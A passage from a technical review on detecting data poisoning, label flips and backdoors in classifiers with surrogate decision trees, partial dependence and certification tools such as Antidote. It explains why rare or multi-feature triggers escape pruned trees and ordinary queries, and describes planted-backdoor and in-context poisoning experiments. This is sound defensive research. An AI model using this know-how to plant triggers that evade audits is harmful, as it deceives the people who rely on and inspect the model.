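Using fifteen neighbours instead of three clearly reduced the loss of accuracy, but both losses are larger than evenly scattered flips should cause. If a quarter of the labels are wrong independently of one another, most of the neighbours will be wrong about 16% of the time with three neighbours and about 2% of the time with fifteen. On the three easier data sets, accuracy fell by 26 to 28 points with three neighbours and by 8 to 9 with fifteen, possibly because the flips were more clustered than intended.

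When a model memorises flipped labels, its decision boundary becomes ragged, with small pockets of wrong answers scattered through each region. A small surrogate tree leaves out these pockets and keeps the same rules as before the flips, so a drop in its fidelity to the model may be the only sign that labels were flipped.

In the lender example, suppose the model memorises every label and the analyst uses the 1,000 training applicants as queries. With the original labels, the two-split tree agrees with the model on 90% of the applicants. After 10% of the labels are flipped at random, agreement falls to about 82%, although the tree is unchanged.

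The fall may be much smaller on new applicants. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) shows in simulations that a random forest can fit mislabelled examples while confining the effect of each to a tiny area around it, because the trees make their errors in different places and the vote averages most of them out. Held-out queries will seldom land in those areas, so an analyst who suspects scattered flips has a reason to measure fidelity on the training inputs as well.

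Lower fidelity is still weak evidence of poisoning, since accidental labelling errors or a model with more complicated rules would have the same effect. But an analyst with access to the training data can check the examples on which the tree and the model disagree. In the lender example, the tree and the memorising model disagree on about 180 applicants after the attack. About 90 of these have flipped labels, and the other 90 were already exceptions to the lender's usual policy. Checking these applicants, who make up fewer than a fifth of the records, would therefore find about 90 of the 100 flips.

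Paracha and colleagues also studied decision trees, but they trained them on the poisoned labels, not as surrogates. With 15% of the UNSW-NB15 labels flipped, the tree's accuracy fell by 15.04% and the random forest's by 8.5%. On BotDroid, which they had reduced to three combined features, the tree's most important feature accounted for 0.90 of the total importance with clean labels and 0.61 with 10% flipped. Importance became more evenly spread across the features in all four data sets. A tree that keeps splitting to fit scattered errors would produce this pattern, because any feature can serve to isolate a mislabelled example. This pattern does not contradict the result of Ghosh and colleagues, which covers only nodes with many examples.

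A surrogate of the forest would probably have changed less than these trees did, since the forest itself was less affected.

### Tests with other explanations

No published experiment appears to have fitted surrogate trees to the same classifier trained with and without flipped labels. The closest studies used other explanation methods or another kind of poisoning.

Imam (2024), in *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems*, tested concentrated flips. "DT" here stands for "digital twin", a computer replica of a patient, not "decision tree". The main model was a random forest that predicted strokes from the records of 5,110 patients. Imam flipped 25 labels so that two-year-olds appeared in the data as stroke patients, then compared four explanations before and after: the forest's own feature importances; SHAP and ELI5, which estimate how much each feature contributes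 to predictions; and LIME, which fits a local surrogate.

The forest's accuracy stayed almost the same, but all four feature rankings changed. Before the attack, age ranked first and body mass index second in the forest's own ranking. After it, blood glucose replaced body mass index in that ranking, gender replaced it in SHAP's, and type of work replaced it in the other two.

The forest's stable 88% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because about 95% of the test patients had not had a stroke and a model that always answered "no stroke" would have scored higher. The changed feature rankings are also hard to interpret, because retraining on clean data might have reordered the less important features too. None of the rankings shows the intended effect of the flips, which was to make the model treat two-year-olds as likely stroke patients. A surrogate tree could show this directly,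 as a leaf that predicts a stroke for very young patients, if the forest learned the rule and the queries included enough small children.

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence that a few wrong labels can change chosen predictions. It tested TabPFN and TabICL, pretrained models that classify a new row of a table by reading labelled rows alongside it. The attack added copies of a target row with the wrong label. One copy changed the prediction for 65% of the targets in TabPFN and 53% in TabICL, and three copies changed almost all of them, with no visible effect on overall performance. The copy's label determined which way the prediction moved. Copies with the correct label pushed only one target to the wrong class across all the tests, and a single such copy corrected most of the predictions that had been wrong without the attack (84%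 in TabPFN and 79% in TabICL). Most of the few targets that withstood five wrongly labelled copies already had a correctly labelled duplicate in the data. The experiment did not use surrogate trees, and a small tree would be unlikely to show a changed prediction for a single row.

#### Feature effects as an alarm

Megdadi and Butt (2025), in *Using XAI Techniques to Detect Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks on Healthcare Applications*, propose an alarm based on global feature effects, which summarise how strongly a feature influences a model's predictions overall. The user chooses features that an attacker might target and sets a threshold for each, and the alarm goes off if a feature's influence crosses its threshold. They explored this for a model that diagnoses an underactive thyroid, where a missed case could delay treatment. They acknowledge that the method needs some prior knowledge of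 the attacker's goal and can raise false alarms or miss attacks.

Partial dependence, a common measure of feature effects, can be more sensitive to changes in the model than a small surrogate tree. It sets one feature to the same value for everyone and averages the model's predictions. In the lender example, the clean model would approve 50% of applicants if they all had incomes under 20,000, because half of them have no missed payments. After the narrow attack on one district, this falls to 40%, assuming that a fifth of the applicants without missed payments live there. A two-level surrogate tree would miss this change. But the average does not show which applicants the model now rejects, so the analyst would still need a deeper tree, or some other search, to find them.

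The same warning sign can appear when the model has not changed. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) points out that these effects depend on both the model and the data used to calculate them. If the share of applicants with missed payments rose from 50% to 60%, the clean model's figure would also fall from 50% to 40%. Calculating the effect on one fixed set of inputs avoids this, but the set has to be trustworthy, because attackers can also manipulate a partial dependence plot by poisoning the data used to calculate it.

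#### A surrogate forest for a drone swarm

Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms*, came closer to testing a surrogate. They simulated drones that form teams to collect data and, as a surrogate for the simulation, trained a random forest on 10,000 solutions to predict which teams would form. They then added examples with falsified drone positions to the forest's training data and used SHAP to compare the clean and poisoned forests.

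Accuracy fell from 91% to 63% as the share of poisoned data rose to 40%. On 100 test samples, the average feature effects of the clean and poisoned forests did not differ significantly at 20% poison (p = 0.26), but they did at 30% (p = 0.0005). Comparing feature effects therefore detected the poisoning only at a high share, even with a clean model as a reference. The study differs from the lender example in three important ways: its surrogate was a forest too large to read, the attack altered features instead of flipping labels, and the poison went into the surrogate's own training data, so the black-box simulation was never poisoned.

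### Antidote and the limits of its proofs

The studies above look for changes after an attack. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) introduced Antidote, a program that can sometimes prove that an attack of a given size could not have changed a tree's prediction. Antidote assumes that the attacker added up to n examples to the training set. Nobody knows which ones, so the proof has to cover every training set that would remain after removing up to n examples.

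One small dataset has 13 numbers labelled "white" or "black". The best split is at 10, and the lower side has 7 white examples and 2 black ones, so the tree classifies the number 5 as white. Checking by brute force whether up to two poisoned examples could have changed that prediction would require training 92 trees. With 1,000 examples and up to 10 poisoned ones, it would require about 10²³ trees.

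Antidote reasons with ranges instead of training all these trees:

1. It calculates the lowest and highest impurity that each split could have after any allowed removal.
2. It keeps every split that might be the best one, and follows the input being tested down the matching branches.
3. At the end of each path, it calculates the lowest and highest possible share of each class.
4. If one class is certain to win in every case, the prediction is proved.

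In the small example, removing two training points can't change the best split. The white share on the lower side starts at 7/9 and can range from 5/7 to 1 after the removals. White is always the majority, so the prediction for 5 can't change.

Drews and colleagues also tested Antidote on trees that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, trained on 13,007 images. With trees of depth 2, it proved that up to 64 poisoned examples, about 0.5% of the training set, could not have changed the predictions for 38 of 100 test images. Some of the other 62 predictions may also be safe, because Antidote can fail to prove a safe prediction when its ranges are wider than the true ones or when it runs out of time or memory.

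Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, extended the method to flipped labels. If c of the N examples in a leaf have a certain label, then after up to l flips the share of that label lies between

(c − l)/N and (c + l)/N

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. For the lender's first group, 39 flips give a lower limit of 0.51, so approval remains certain as long as the flips can't change the splits that define the group. The user can also restrict the flips to one part of the data, such as women with a negative label.

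The next table gives the share of test predictions that Meyer and colleagues could prove when the flips might be anywhere in the training set.

| Data set | 0.05% flipped | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 92.1% | 7.1% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 81.9% | 71.5% | 47.8% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| Adult Income | 95.8% | 72.9% | 70.2% | 34.8% | Out of memory |

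These flip rates are far below the 5% to 25% in the experiments on random flips, because the proofs must cover the worst placement of every flip. With 0.4% of the COMPAS labels flipped, the method proved that predictions would not change for 50.4% of White women, but it could not prove this for any Black people. Random tests also found more reversals for Black people, so weakness in the proof method does not fully explain the difference.

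These guarantees assume that only a limited number of the tree's own training labels are wrong, so an analyst can't apply them to a surrogate tree by counting the flips in the original training set. The black-box model supplies every label used to fit a surrogate, as *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) describes, and a few flips in the model's training data can change many of its predictions. In the lender example, 41 flips reverse the model's decision for the whole first group. If the analyst fits the surrogate to 10,000 queries with the same mix of applicants, about 1,000 of its labels will change, and a guarantee that allows for 41 wrong labels will not cover them.

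To extend the guarantee, someone would first have to prove a limit on how many of the model's answers the original flips could change. The analyst could then use that limit as l when testing the surrogate. Meyer and colleagues' method can't provide the limit for a neural network or a random forest, because it works only on algorithms that learn a single decision tree. Without the limit, running the method on a surrogate shows only whether the tree's prediction would stay the same if a few of the model's answers changed. This is a useful check on the tree's stability, but it doesn't guarantee anything about flips in the model's training data.

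## Finding accidental flaws in training data with extracted trees

The best practical evidence that surrogate trees can expose problems in training data comes from accidental flaws. Most of these flaws are shortcuts. For example, a model that separates waterbirds from landbirds may learn to rely on water in the background, and then misclassify a landbird photographed beside a lake.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a backdoor trigger works much like other misleading correlations in training data. Some of these correlations exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how people collect the data, for instance if a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. An attacker can deliberately create a correlation like the one with the signature by adding a coloured patch to some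 images and relabelling them.

If a tree can reveal the signature, it might also reveal the patch. But this is evidence by analogy, and shortcuts are easier to find than triggers. A shortcut is usually common in the training data and in any test data collected the same way, so ordinary queries contain it and splitting on it can greatly increase the tree's fidelity. A trigger may appear in only a few training examples and in no clean test data. An attacker can also choose a trigger that looks normal, whereas nobody is trying to hide a shortcut.

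### Trustee's case studies

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee, their tree-extraction program, to published network-security models whose code and data were public. They reproduced each model's results, extracted a tree, looked for suspicious splits, and then ran the model on altered or new traffic.

| Task | Model | Data | Fidelity | Tree size | Suspicious split | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
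| Recognising VPN traffic | Convolutional neural network | ISCX VPN-nonVPN | 1.00 | 3 splits | Byte 49 of the input | F1 fell from 0.955 to 0.398 when the first 128 bytes changed |
| Detecting Heartbleed attacks | Random forest | CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.99 | 899 nodes, pruned to 3 branches | Largest packet from the server | The model missed all 1,000 new attacks |
| Detecting intrusions | nPrintML | CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.99 | At most 47 nodes, pruned to 4 branches | Bits of the time-to-live field | Average F1 was 0.282 on campus traffic |
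| Detecting the Mirai attack | Kitsune, a set of autoencoders | Mirai recording | 0.99 (0.94 when pruned) | Pruned to 3 branches | Number of recent packets | Anomaly scores fell when the attack sent packets more slowly |

Fidelity here is an F1 score for the first three models and R² for Kitsune, which outputs an anomaly score instead of a class.

The VPN model reads 784 raw bytes from each session, and its developers had reported almost perfect results. The tree matched all the model's decisions on the test cases using only bytes 43, 47 and 49, none of which has anything to do with VPNs. Jacobs and colleagues examined the recordings and found that the ordinary traffic always included an Ethernet header, a block of addressing information, while about 90% of the VPN traffic did not. The same byte position therefore held different information in the two classes. In most VPN samples, byte 49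 was a protocol number, either 6 or 17. In the ordinary traffic, it was part of a machine's hardware address and was usually higher than 17.

They then changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic. The tree's rules would have misclassified all of these samples, but the network's F1 stayed at 0.955 because the network could rely on other bytes affected by the same flaw. Its F1 fell only when they changed whole ranges, to 0.856 for bytes 32 to 63 and 0.734 for the first 64 bytes. The tree had helped the researchers find a real flaw in the data, but despite its perfect fidelity it didn't show which bytes the network needed, and deleting only the three bytes would have left the shortcut in place.

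Heartbleed is a software bug that lets an attacker make a server send back part of its memory, so an unusually large reply is a real sign of an attack. But when the researchers removed packet size from the data, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. The recordings showed that the attacker had never closed the connection between requests, which inflated both features. The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks that did close it, and the forest detected none of them. The largest packets in the new attacks were about as big as before, so the tree's root split would probably have caught them. Again, the tree helped to find the flaw but did not correctly describe how the model would treat changed inputs.

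Heartbleed was also extremely rare in the original data, with only three examples in the quarter set aside for testing. The researchers copied examples of the rare classes until all 14 classes were equally common, then retrained the forest. Heartbleed now made up about 7% of the data, enough to get one of the three branches left after pruning. This rebalancing relied on the attack having its own label, so an investigator can't do the same for a backdoor that nobody has identified.

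nPrintML uses 4,480 features, most of them single bits from the headers of a connection's first five packets. Its tree relied on time-to-live, a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and drops by one at each router. In this data set, the attacks came from outside the network and the normal traffic from inside, so the counter gave away the answer. Removing it was not enough to fix the model. The researchers kept deleting prominent features and retraining until only one header field remained, and the F1 score was still 0.990.

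On about 12 hours of traffic from a university campus, the model found none of the denial-of-service attempts and only 14% of the port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services. The tree helped to explain the missed scans. Its rule for identifying scans amounted to checking that the connection had no second packet, which was true of most scans in the training data but few on the campus.

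Kitsune's scores depended mainly on the volume of traffic. The attack in its Mirai recording produced about six times as many packets per second as normal traffic, and when the researchers spaced out the attack's packets, the scores fell to the normal range. They had chosen this case because an earlier study had criticised it, so the tree mostly confirmed an existing suspicion.

Jacobs and colleagues list three more models with "likely" or "potential" problems, so all seven models they examined had at least a suspected flaw. They studied only models they could fully reproduce, and they caution that these do not represent the field. Because they included no models known to be sound, the study can't show how often a tree would wrongly suggest a flaw.

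### Correcting the data in rounds

Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues used extracted trees to decide what data to collect next (*In Search of netUnicorn*, 2023). To detect attackers guessing passwords on a web server, they trained models on traffic from a university campus and tested them on traffic from commercial cloud services. In each round, they trained a neural network, boosted trees, a random forest and TabNet (a neural network for tables). They then used Trustee to extract a tree from each model, and changed how they collected data if the top split looked wrong.

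In the first round, all four models had a perfect F1 score on the campus data but only 0.56 to 0.66 on the cloud data. The four trees had identical top splits, and the root tested whether time-to-live was at most 63. Almost all the campus machines that produced normal traffic had the same time-to-live value, so the models treated other values as signs of an attack. Most of their errors on the cloud data were therefore false alarms. The researchers collected new data from a more varied set of machines.

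In the second round, the root of every tree was the initial window size, a number in the server's first packet that limits how much data the other side may send at once. An overloaded server might lower it, so it could be weakly related to an attack. But the researchers judged that it should not be the main evidence of one, especially as the models still performed poorly on the cloud data. They changed the attack tool to open a new connection for each password, and added more normal traffic with greater variety.

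In the third round, the top splits used packet size and how much it varied. The researchers considered these reasonable signs of repetitive login attempts. The table below gives the F1 scores on the cloud data, including a comparison in which they simply deleted the suspicious feature.

| Training data | Neural network | Boosted trees | Random forest | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
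| First round, time-to-live deleted | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Second round | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Second round, window size deleted | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Third round | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The large improvement in the third round does not prove that window size was the problem, because the researchers changed both the attack and the normal traffic. Deleting a single feature is a cleaner test of its effect. Deleting time-to-live helped three of the four models, and deleting window size helped two. The boosted trees got slightly worse both times, perhaps because other features carried the same misleading information. A shortage of data does not explain the low scores either, at least in the first round, because all four models still scored 0.57 or lower after the researchers doubled the data without changing how they collected it.

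The researchers also used LIME and SHAP to score the features for 100 randomly chosen inputs. In the first round, time-to-live was the most important feature for all 100. In the second round the two methods pointed to window size, and in the third they showed no obvious shortcut. These results are useful support because the methods work differently, but they revealed no problems beyond those already visible in the trees. Beltiukov and colleagues add that high scores on individual inputs are not enough to conclude that a model has learned a shortcut. A tree also gives the threshold and the share of traffic on each side of it, which makes the overall rule easier to see.

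Although the models had no obvious shortcut, they missed more attacks when the researchers switched to a different password-guessing tool, so their average F1 score was only about 0.85. Training on traffic from both tools raised the score to about 0.93.

### A rare shortcut that pruning removed

A more recent use of Trustee involved a much rarer pattern. *Building Trust in Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems Through XAI Methods* (Fu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, examined a neural network that detects attacks on a car's internal network by classifying groups of 64 consecutive messages. Trustee produced a full tree with 95 nodes and a pruned tree that splits only once, on the shortest gap between messages of the same type.

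On 10,000 test groups, the pruned tree had a fidelity of 96.1% and the full tree 95.4%, so an analyst who looked only at fidelity would have preferred the pruned one. But the full tree had another rule near the top, which predicted an attack if the gap was not unusually short but any of the messages came from an interface called can9. This rule covered 147 groups, of which 140 were attacks through the car's diagnostic system. The network had flagged 141 of the groups sampled from the recordings of diagnostic attacks. The full tree missed one of these, and the pruned tree missed them all.

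Fu suspected that the network had learned a coincidence in the data set between traffic on can9 and diagnostic attacks. SHAP supported this. The can9 interface was the most influential of the 82 features for the groups covered by the can9 rule, but ranked 73rd for the groups with short gaps. The next test would be to remove the feature, which Fu left to future work. That test matters because the network in the VPN case turned out not to need the features in the tree.

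This suspected shortcut affected about 1.5% of the test groups, so it was closer in scale to a targeted attack than the flaws in the other studies were. It was still easier to find than a backdoor because the test data contained many examples of it.

### Trees as signs of a change in the data

Chowdhury (2021), in the master's thesis *Novel Examination of Interpretable Surrogates and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, found trees unreliable for checking whether new data resemble the old. The thesis compared three artificial data sets of 5,000 points, each with two features. The same rule assigned the labels in all three, but the points were concentrated in different areas. Two of the data sets produced almost identical trees, while the tree for the third began with a different feature.

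Two data sets can therefore have different inputs but produce similar trees, or share a labelling rule but produce different trees. Chowdhury fitted these trees directly to labelled data, not to a model's answers, but surrogates have a related problem. In a second experiment, with surrogates of neural networks, fidelity was highest when the queries used to fit and test the tree came from the same distribution. Trees fitted to queries that resembled the original data often did poorly on points spread evenly over a wider area.

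### Deciding whether a split is legitimate

A tree can show that a model's answers follow a feature, but a person has to decide whether they should. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* stresses that this depends on the task. For example, water in the background is a shortcut when classifying birds by anatomy but the right evidence when classifying them by habitat.

Some splits are hard even for a specialist to judge. In the Heartbleed tree, lower splits used the port number, which identifies the service a connection is for, to recognise password guessing against two services, FTP and SSH. Jacobs and colleagues call this a likely shortcut. Using the port makes sense for telling the two attacks apart, since FTP normally uses port 21 and SSH port 22, but it does little to distinguish an attacker from a legitimate user of the same service.

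In the confirmed cases, the researchers worked out what the feature measured and why it might differ between the classes. They then looked for the cause in the recordings or the layout of the network, and finally changed the traffic and reran the model. Confirming a flaw this way requires access to the data and knowledge of how it was collected. It would be harder with poisoned data, because an attacker can disguise the cause or choose a rule that looks legitimate, as in the lender example.

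### Reviewers who don't know what to look for

The reviewers in these studies often had a hint that something was wrong. Beltiukov and colleagues knew their models failed on the cloud data, and Jacobs and colleagues knew about the earlier criticism of Kitsune. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens without such a hint.

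They trained neural networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and tied one class in the training images to a planted signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as dependent on the signal if adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes changed the prediction to the chosen class for more than 85% of them. The calculation is almost the same as for a backdoor's attack success rate, so the experiment resembles a backdoor more closely than the network-security cases do.

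The team tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces a heat map of the pixels that influenced a prediction.
- Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined, such as stripes.
- Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew the signal and tested for it, the heat maps and concept scores could detect the tag and the stripes but did poorly on the blur. When they examined only images without the signal, as someone unaware of it would, none of the methods reliably exposed the problem. The heat maps also tended to highlight the tag in networks that did not depend on it, so they could raise false alarms.

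They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives the median ratings for the classifier that depended on a planted signal, so lower ratings are better.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible signals | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
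| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who knew about the possible signals and saw concept scores tended to reject the classifier. Some of the caution was indiscriminate, since people who saw influential training examples gave the sound classifier a median of 3 as well.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test surrogate trees, and they say it is unclear whether their findings extend beyond images. One clear advantage of trees that use named features over concept scores is that the reader does not have to think of the right feature in advance. For example, time-to-live appeared at the root of the netUnicorn trees without anyone asking about it.

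Other parts of the problem also apply to trees. If the queries never contain the signal, splitting on it does not improve the tree's fit, just as the heat maps revealed little when the images lacked the tag. If the signal appears in the tree, the reader still has to recognise that it is wrong. A fair test would give reviewers a mix of trees from sound and flawed models without telling them what kind of flaw to expect. Neither Jacobs and colleagues nor Beltiukov and colleagues ran such a test.

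## Whether a backdoor shows up in the surrogate tree

A backdoor can appear in a surrogate tree only if some of the queries contain its trigger, and clean data rarely do. Khan and Abusager's backdoored forests, for example, performed almost normally on clean images, so a tree fitted to their predictions on those images would have almost no unusual behaviour to copy.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that fits global surrogate trees to backdoored classifiers and checks the trees for the trigger. The best available guides are experiments on related methods and the calculation used to choose a tree's splits.

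### One trigger feature and 10,000 queries

Suppose an analyst runs 10,000 queries through a model with a simple backdoor. The trigger is a yes/no feature, and whenever it is "yes" the model predicts class 1. On all other queries, the model predicts class 0 and class 1 equally often.

If a share q of the queries carries the trigger, the share that gets class 1 is (1 + q)/2. The Gini impurity at the root, which measures how mixed the classes are, is then (1 − q²)/2. A split on the trigger makes one side pure and leaves the other side evenly mixed, for a weighted impurity of (1 − q)/2. The gain from the split is the difference:

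(1 − q²)/2 − (1 − q)/2 = q(1 − q)/2

The trigger competes for splits with the features that drive the model's normal behaviour. Suppose one of these features divides the queries in half, and the model predicts class 1 for 80% of the untriggered queries in one half and 20% in the other. Without any triggered queries, splitting on this feature lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.32, a gain of 0.18. If a fraction q of the queries contain the trigger, the gain falls to 0.18 × (1 − q)², because they add class 1 predictions to both halves.

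| Queries with the trigger | Gain from the trigger | Gain from the ordinary feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.180 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.176 |
| 10% | 0.045 | 0.146 |
| 20% | 0.080 | 0.115 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.045 |

If no query contains the trigger, the trigger feature has the same value in every row, so the learner can't split on it at any depth. Adding any number of queries without the trigger doesn't change this.

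When 1% of queries contain the trigger, all 100 of them get class 1. The chance of this would be about 1 in 10³⁰ if the trigger had no effect. But the Gini gain from a split also depends on how many queries it sorts, and the ordinary feature sorts far more. Its gain is about 36 times larger, so the tree uses that feature for its root split.

The trigger has a higher gain than the ordinary feature once it appears in about 26% of the queries. Its gain is highest when half the queries contain it, and it would then be at the top of the tree.

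### Rare triggers surface in nearly pure groups

The tree can still split on a rare trigger lower down, after the ordinary features have separated most of the classes. Suppose a node contains 2,000 queries, of which 20 carry the trigger and get class 1, while the other 1,980 get class 0. The impurity is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0198. A split on the trigger removes all of it, and no other split can do better. In an evenly mixed group of the same size, splitting on the trigger would reduce impurity by only about 0.005, and any feature that helped to sort the other 1,980 queries could reduce it more.

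The tree usually has to split on the trigger in several places. In the model, the trigger overrides everything else, but a tree that has already split on other features needs a separate copy of the rule in each group that would otherwise get class 0. If there are five such groups of 1,000 queries each, and about 1% of queries contain the trigger, the model's single rule becomes five leaves of about 10 queries each.

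Limiting the tree's size removes the leaves that reveal the backdoor. A minimum leaf size of 20 would rule out all five, even though 100 queries carried the trigger. A depth limit of four would also remove them if the ordinary rules already use four levels.

The tree-growing methods described earlier can each miss the trigger for a different reason. TREPAN would stop at the group of 2,000, because 99% of its queries there get the same class and it requires only 95%. The method by Bastani and colleagues multiplies the gain by the group's share of all inputs, here 20%, which gives about 0.004. It would therefore first split an evenly mixed region that held only 1% of the inputs, if the split were perfect, because that split scores 0.005. Trustee might grow the right leaves but would probably prune them.

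A tree that omits the trigger loses very little fidelity. It would disagree with the model on about 50 of the 10,000 queries, so its fidelity could still be 99.5%. Its fidelity on the triggered queries alone would be 50%, but the analyst can't calculate that figure without knowing the trigger.

If size limits keep a backdoor out of the surrogate tree, one option is to grow a second tree without them and have a program search it for tiny leaves where the same feature leads to the same outcome. Overfitting also produces tiny leaves, but it would rarely repeat that combination in five separate places.

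### When the training data contain no trigger

Some attacks leave no triggered inputs in the poisoned training set, which would otherwise be an obvious source of triggered queries. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied a backdoor that an attacker installs by changing only the labels, not the images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attack changed 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels. The network then classified 99.7% of triggered images from the class under attack as the attacker's chosen class. A surrogate tree fitted to the network's answers on those training images would have no trigger to split on.

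The wrong labels are still in the data, so an analyst can look for those instead. Dey and Islam checked whether each image's label matched the labels of similar images. For an attack that disguised dogs as cats, the check had an AUROC of 0.546, where guessing would score 0.5, when it used the poisoned network's features to find similar images. With features from a network that had not been trained on those labels, the AUROC was 0.967. The poisoned network had learned to group the mislabelled images with their false class, so their labels appeared to match those of similar images.

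Detecting flipped labels well did not guarantee a safe model. On two of the four pairs of classes, a method called Confident Learning detected flipped labels better than Dey and Islam's audit. But on the dog images, the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often after retraining on the data that Confident Learning had kept.

### Varying features on purpose

An analyst can create triggered queries without knowing the trigger by changing the features of real inputs. The simplest approach is to take 1,000 inputs, set one feature to "yes" in all of them and run the model, then set it to "no" and run the model again. The analyst repeats this for every feature, which takes 200,000 runs for 100 yes/no features. In the example above, setting the trigger to "yes" would raise the share of class 1 predictions from about 50% to 100%. The analyst would see this in the counts before fitting any tree.

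The analyst can make the trigger prominent in a tree by setting each yes/no feature at random with equal odds. Each feature is then "yes" in about half the queries, so any one-feature trigger gets its maximum gain of 0.125. Many of these queries would describe impossible people or transactions, and the resulting tree could badly misrepresent the model's normal behaviour, as it did for the credit card customers in Taiwan. The analyst would therefore use this tree only to find features that deserve a closer look.

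Random queries are much less useful when the trigger consists of several features. If the trigger requires k yes/no features to have particular values, a random query matches it with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten features.

The gain falls faster still, because an ordinary tree splits on one feature at a time. A split on one of the trigger's features doubles the share of triggered queries on one side and removes them from the other. The gain works out at

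1 / (2 × 4ᵏ)

| Features in the trigger | Random queries that match | Gain from splitting on one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.0000005 |

With 10,000 queries, an irrelevant feature has an average gain of about 0.00005 by chance. One feature of a five-feature trigger has about ten times that gain, but one feature of a ten-feature trigger has only about a hundredth of the chance gain. About ten of the 10,000 queries would match the whole ten-feature trigger, and the model would assign all of them to class 1, but gain would not reliably distinguish the trigger's features from irrelevant ones. It would take about a million queries for the first correct feature's expected gain from the trigger to match the average gain an irrelevant feature has by chance.

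Testing every combination of feature values quickly becomes impossible. With 100 yes/no features, there are 19,800 ways to set two of them and about 18 quadrillion ways to set ten. Numerical features add even more combinations because each can take many values. Deliberately varying the inputs can therefore expose a one-feature trigger reliably and may expose one with two or three features, but finding nothing is only weak evidence against triggers that use more features.

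### A planted backdoor in intrusion detection

The experiment closest to a direct test comes from network security. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor in two kinds of detector, a random forest of 100 trees and a neural network with five layers of 512 neurons. They used two network traffic datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017, each with over 2 million connections.

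The trigger was a slight variation in time-to-live between packets of the same connection. The trained detectors classified at least 99.8% of attacks with this variation as harmless. Their accuracy on ordinary traffic was between 98.9% and 99.8%.

Ordinary queries would be very unlikely to reveal this backdoor. Only 7 connections in UNSW-NB15 had any variation in time-to-live, so a random sample of 10,000 would have at most about a 3% chance of including one. CIC-IDS-2017 had 965 such connections, or about 4 in every 10,000.

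#### What the effect plots showed

Bachl and colleagues got around this shortage with partial dependence plots, which deliberately vary a feature's value and show the average prediction at each value. For the neural network trained on CIC-IDS-2017, the curve for variation in time-to-live had a deep notch at certain low values, where the average prediction moved sharply towards "normal". This feature should hardly affect the result, so they took the notch as evidence of a backdoor. A surrogate tree fitted to the same altered connections could represent the notch with two thresholds and a "normal" leaf between them.

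The curve for a connection's average time-to-live also showed a clear effect on the predictions. This effect made just as little sense, but nobody had planted it. It arose because attacks and normal traffic had different time-to-live values in both data sets. (The nPrintML detector in Jacobs and colleagues' study had relied on the same flaw in CIC-IDS-2017.) This flaw could mislead someone comparing surrogate trees of a clean and a backdoored detector. Both trees might have time-to-live near the top because of it, and the analyst could easily miss the backdoor's use of a closely related feature in one of them.

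#### Pruning the forest and the network

To remove the backdoor from the forests, the team deleted leaves that clean validation data rarely or never reached. Later versions of the method considered only leaves that predicted "normal", since an attacker presumably wants attacks to look harmless. When several leaves were equally rare, the final version deleted the shallowest ones first, assuming that a backdoor needs fewer conditions than real traffic patterns.

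On UNSW-NB15, deleting leaves almost eliminated the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed above 99% even with 90% of the leaves deleted, and the method still worked with only 1% of the validation data. On CIC-IDS-2017, the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to ordinary connections with varying time-to-live, which made the backdoor harder to separate from normal behaviour.

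Pruning repaired the forest on UNSW-NB15 because the backdoor depended on leaves that clean data hardly used. Pruning a surrogate tree in the same way would delete the evidence of the backdoor and leave the black-box model unchanged. Someone who has the forest itself could use the team's ranking to find the rarely used "normal" leaves and, before deleting them, check whether many depend on the same odd condition.

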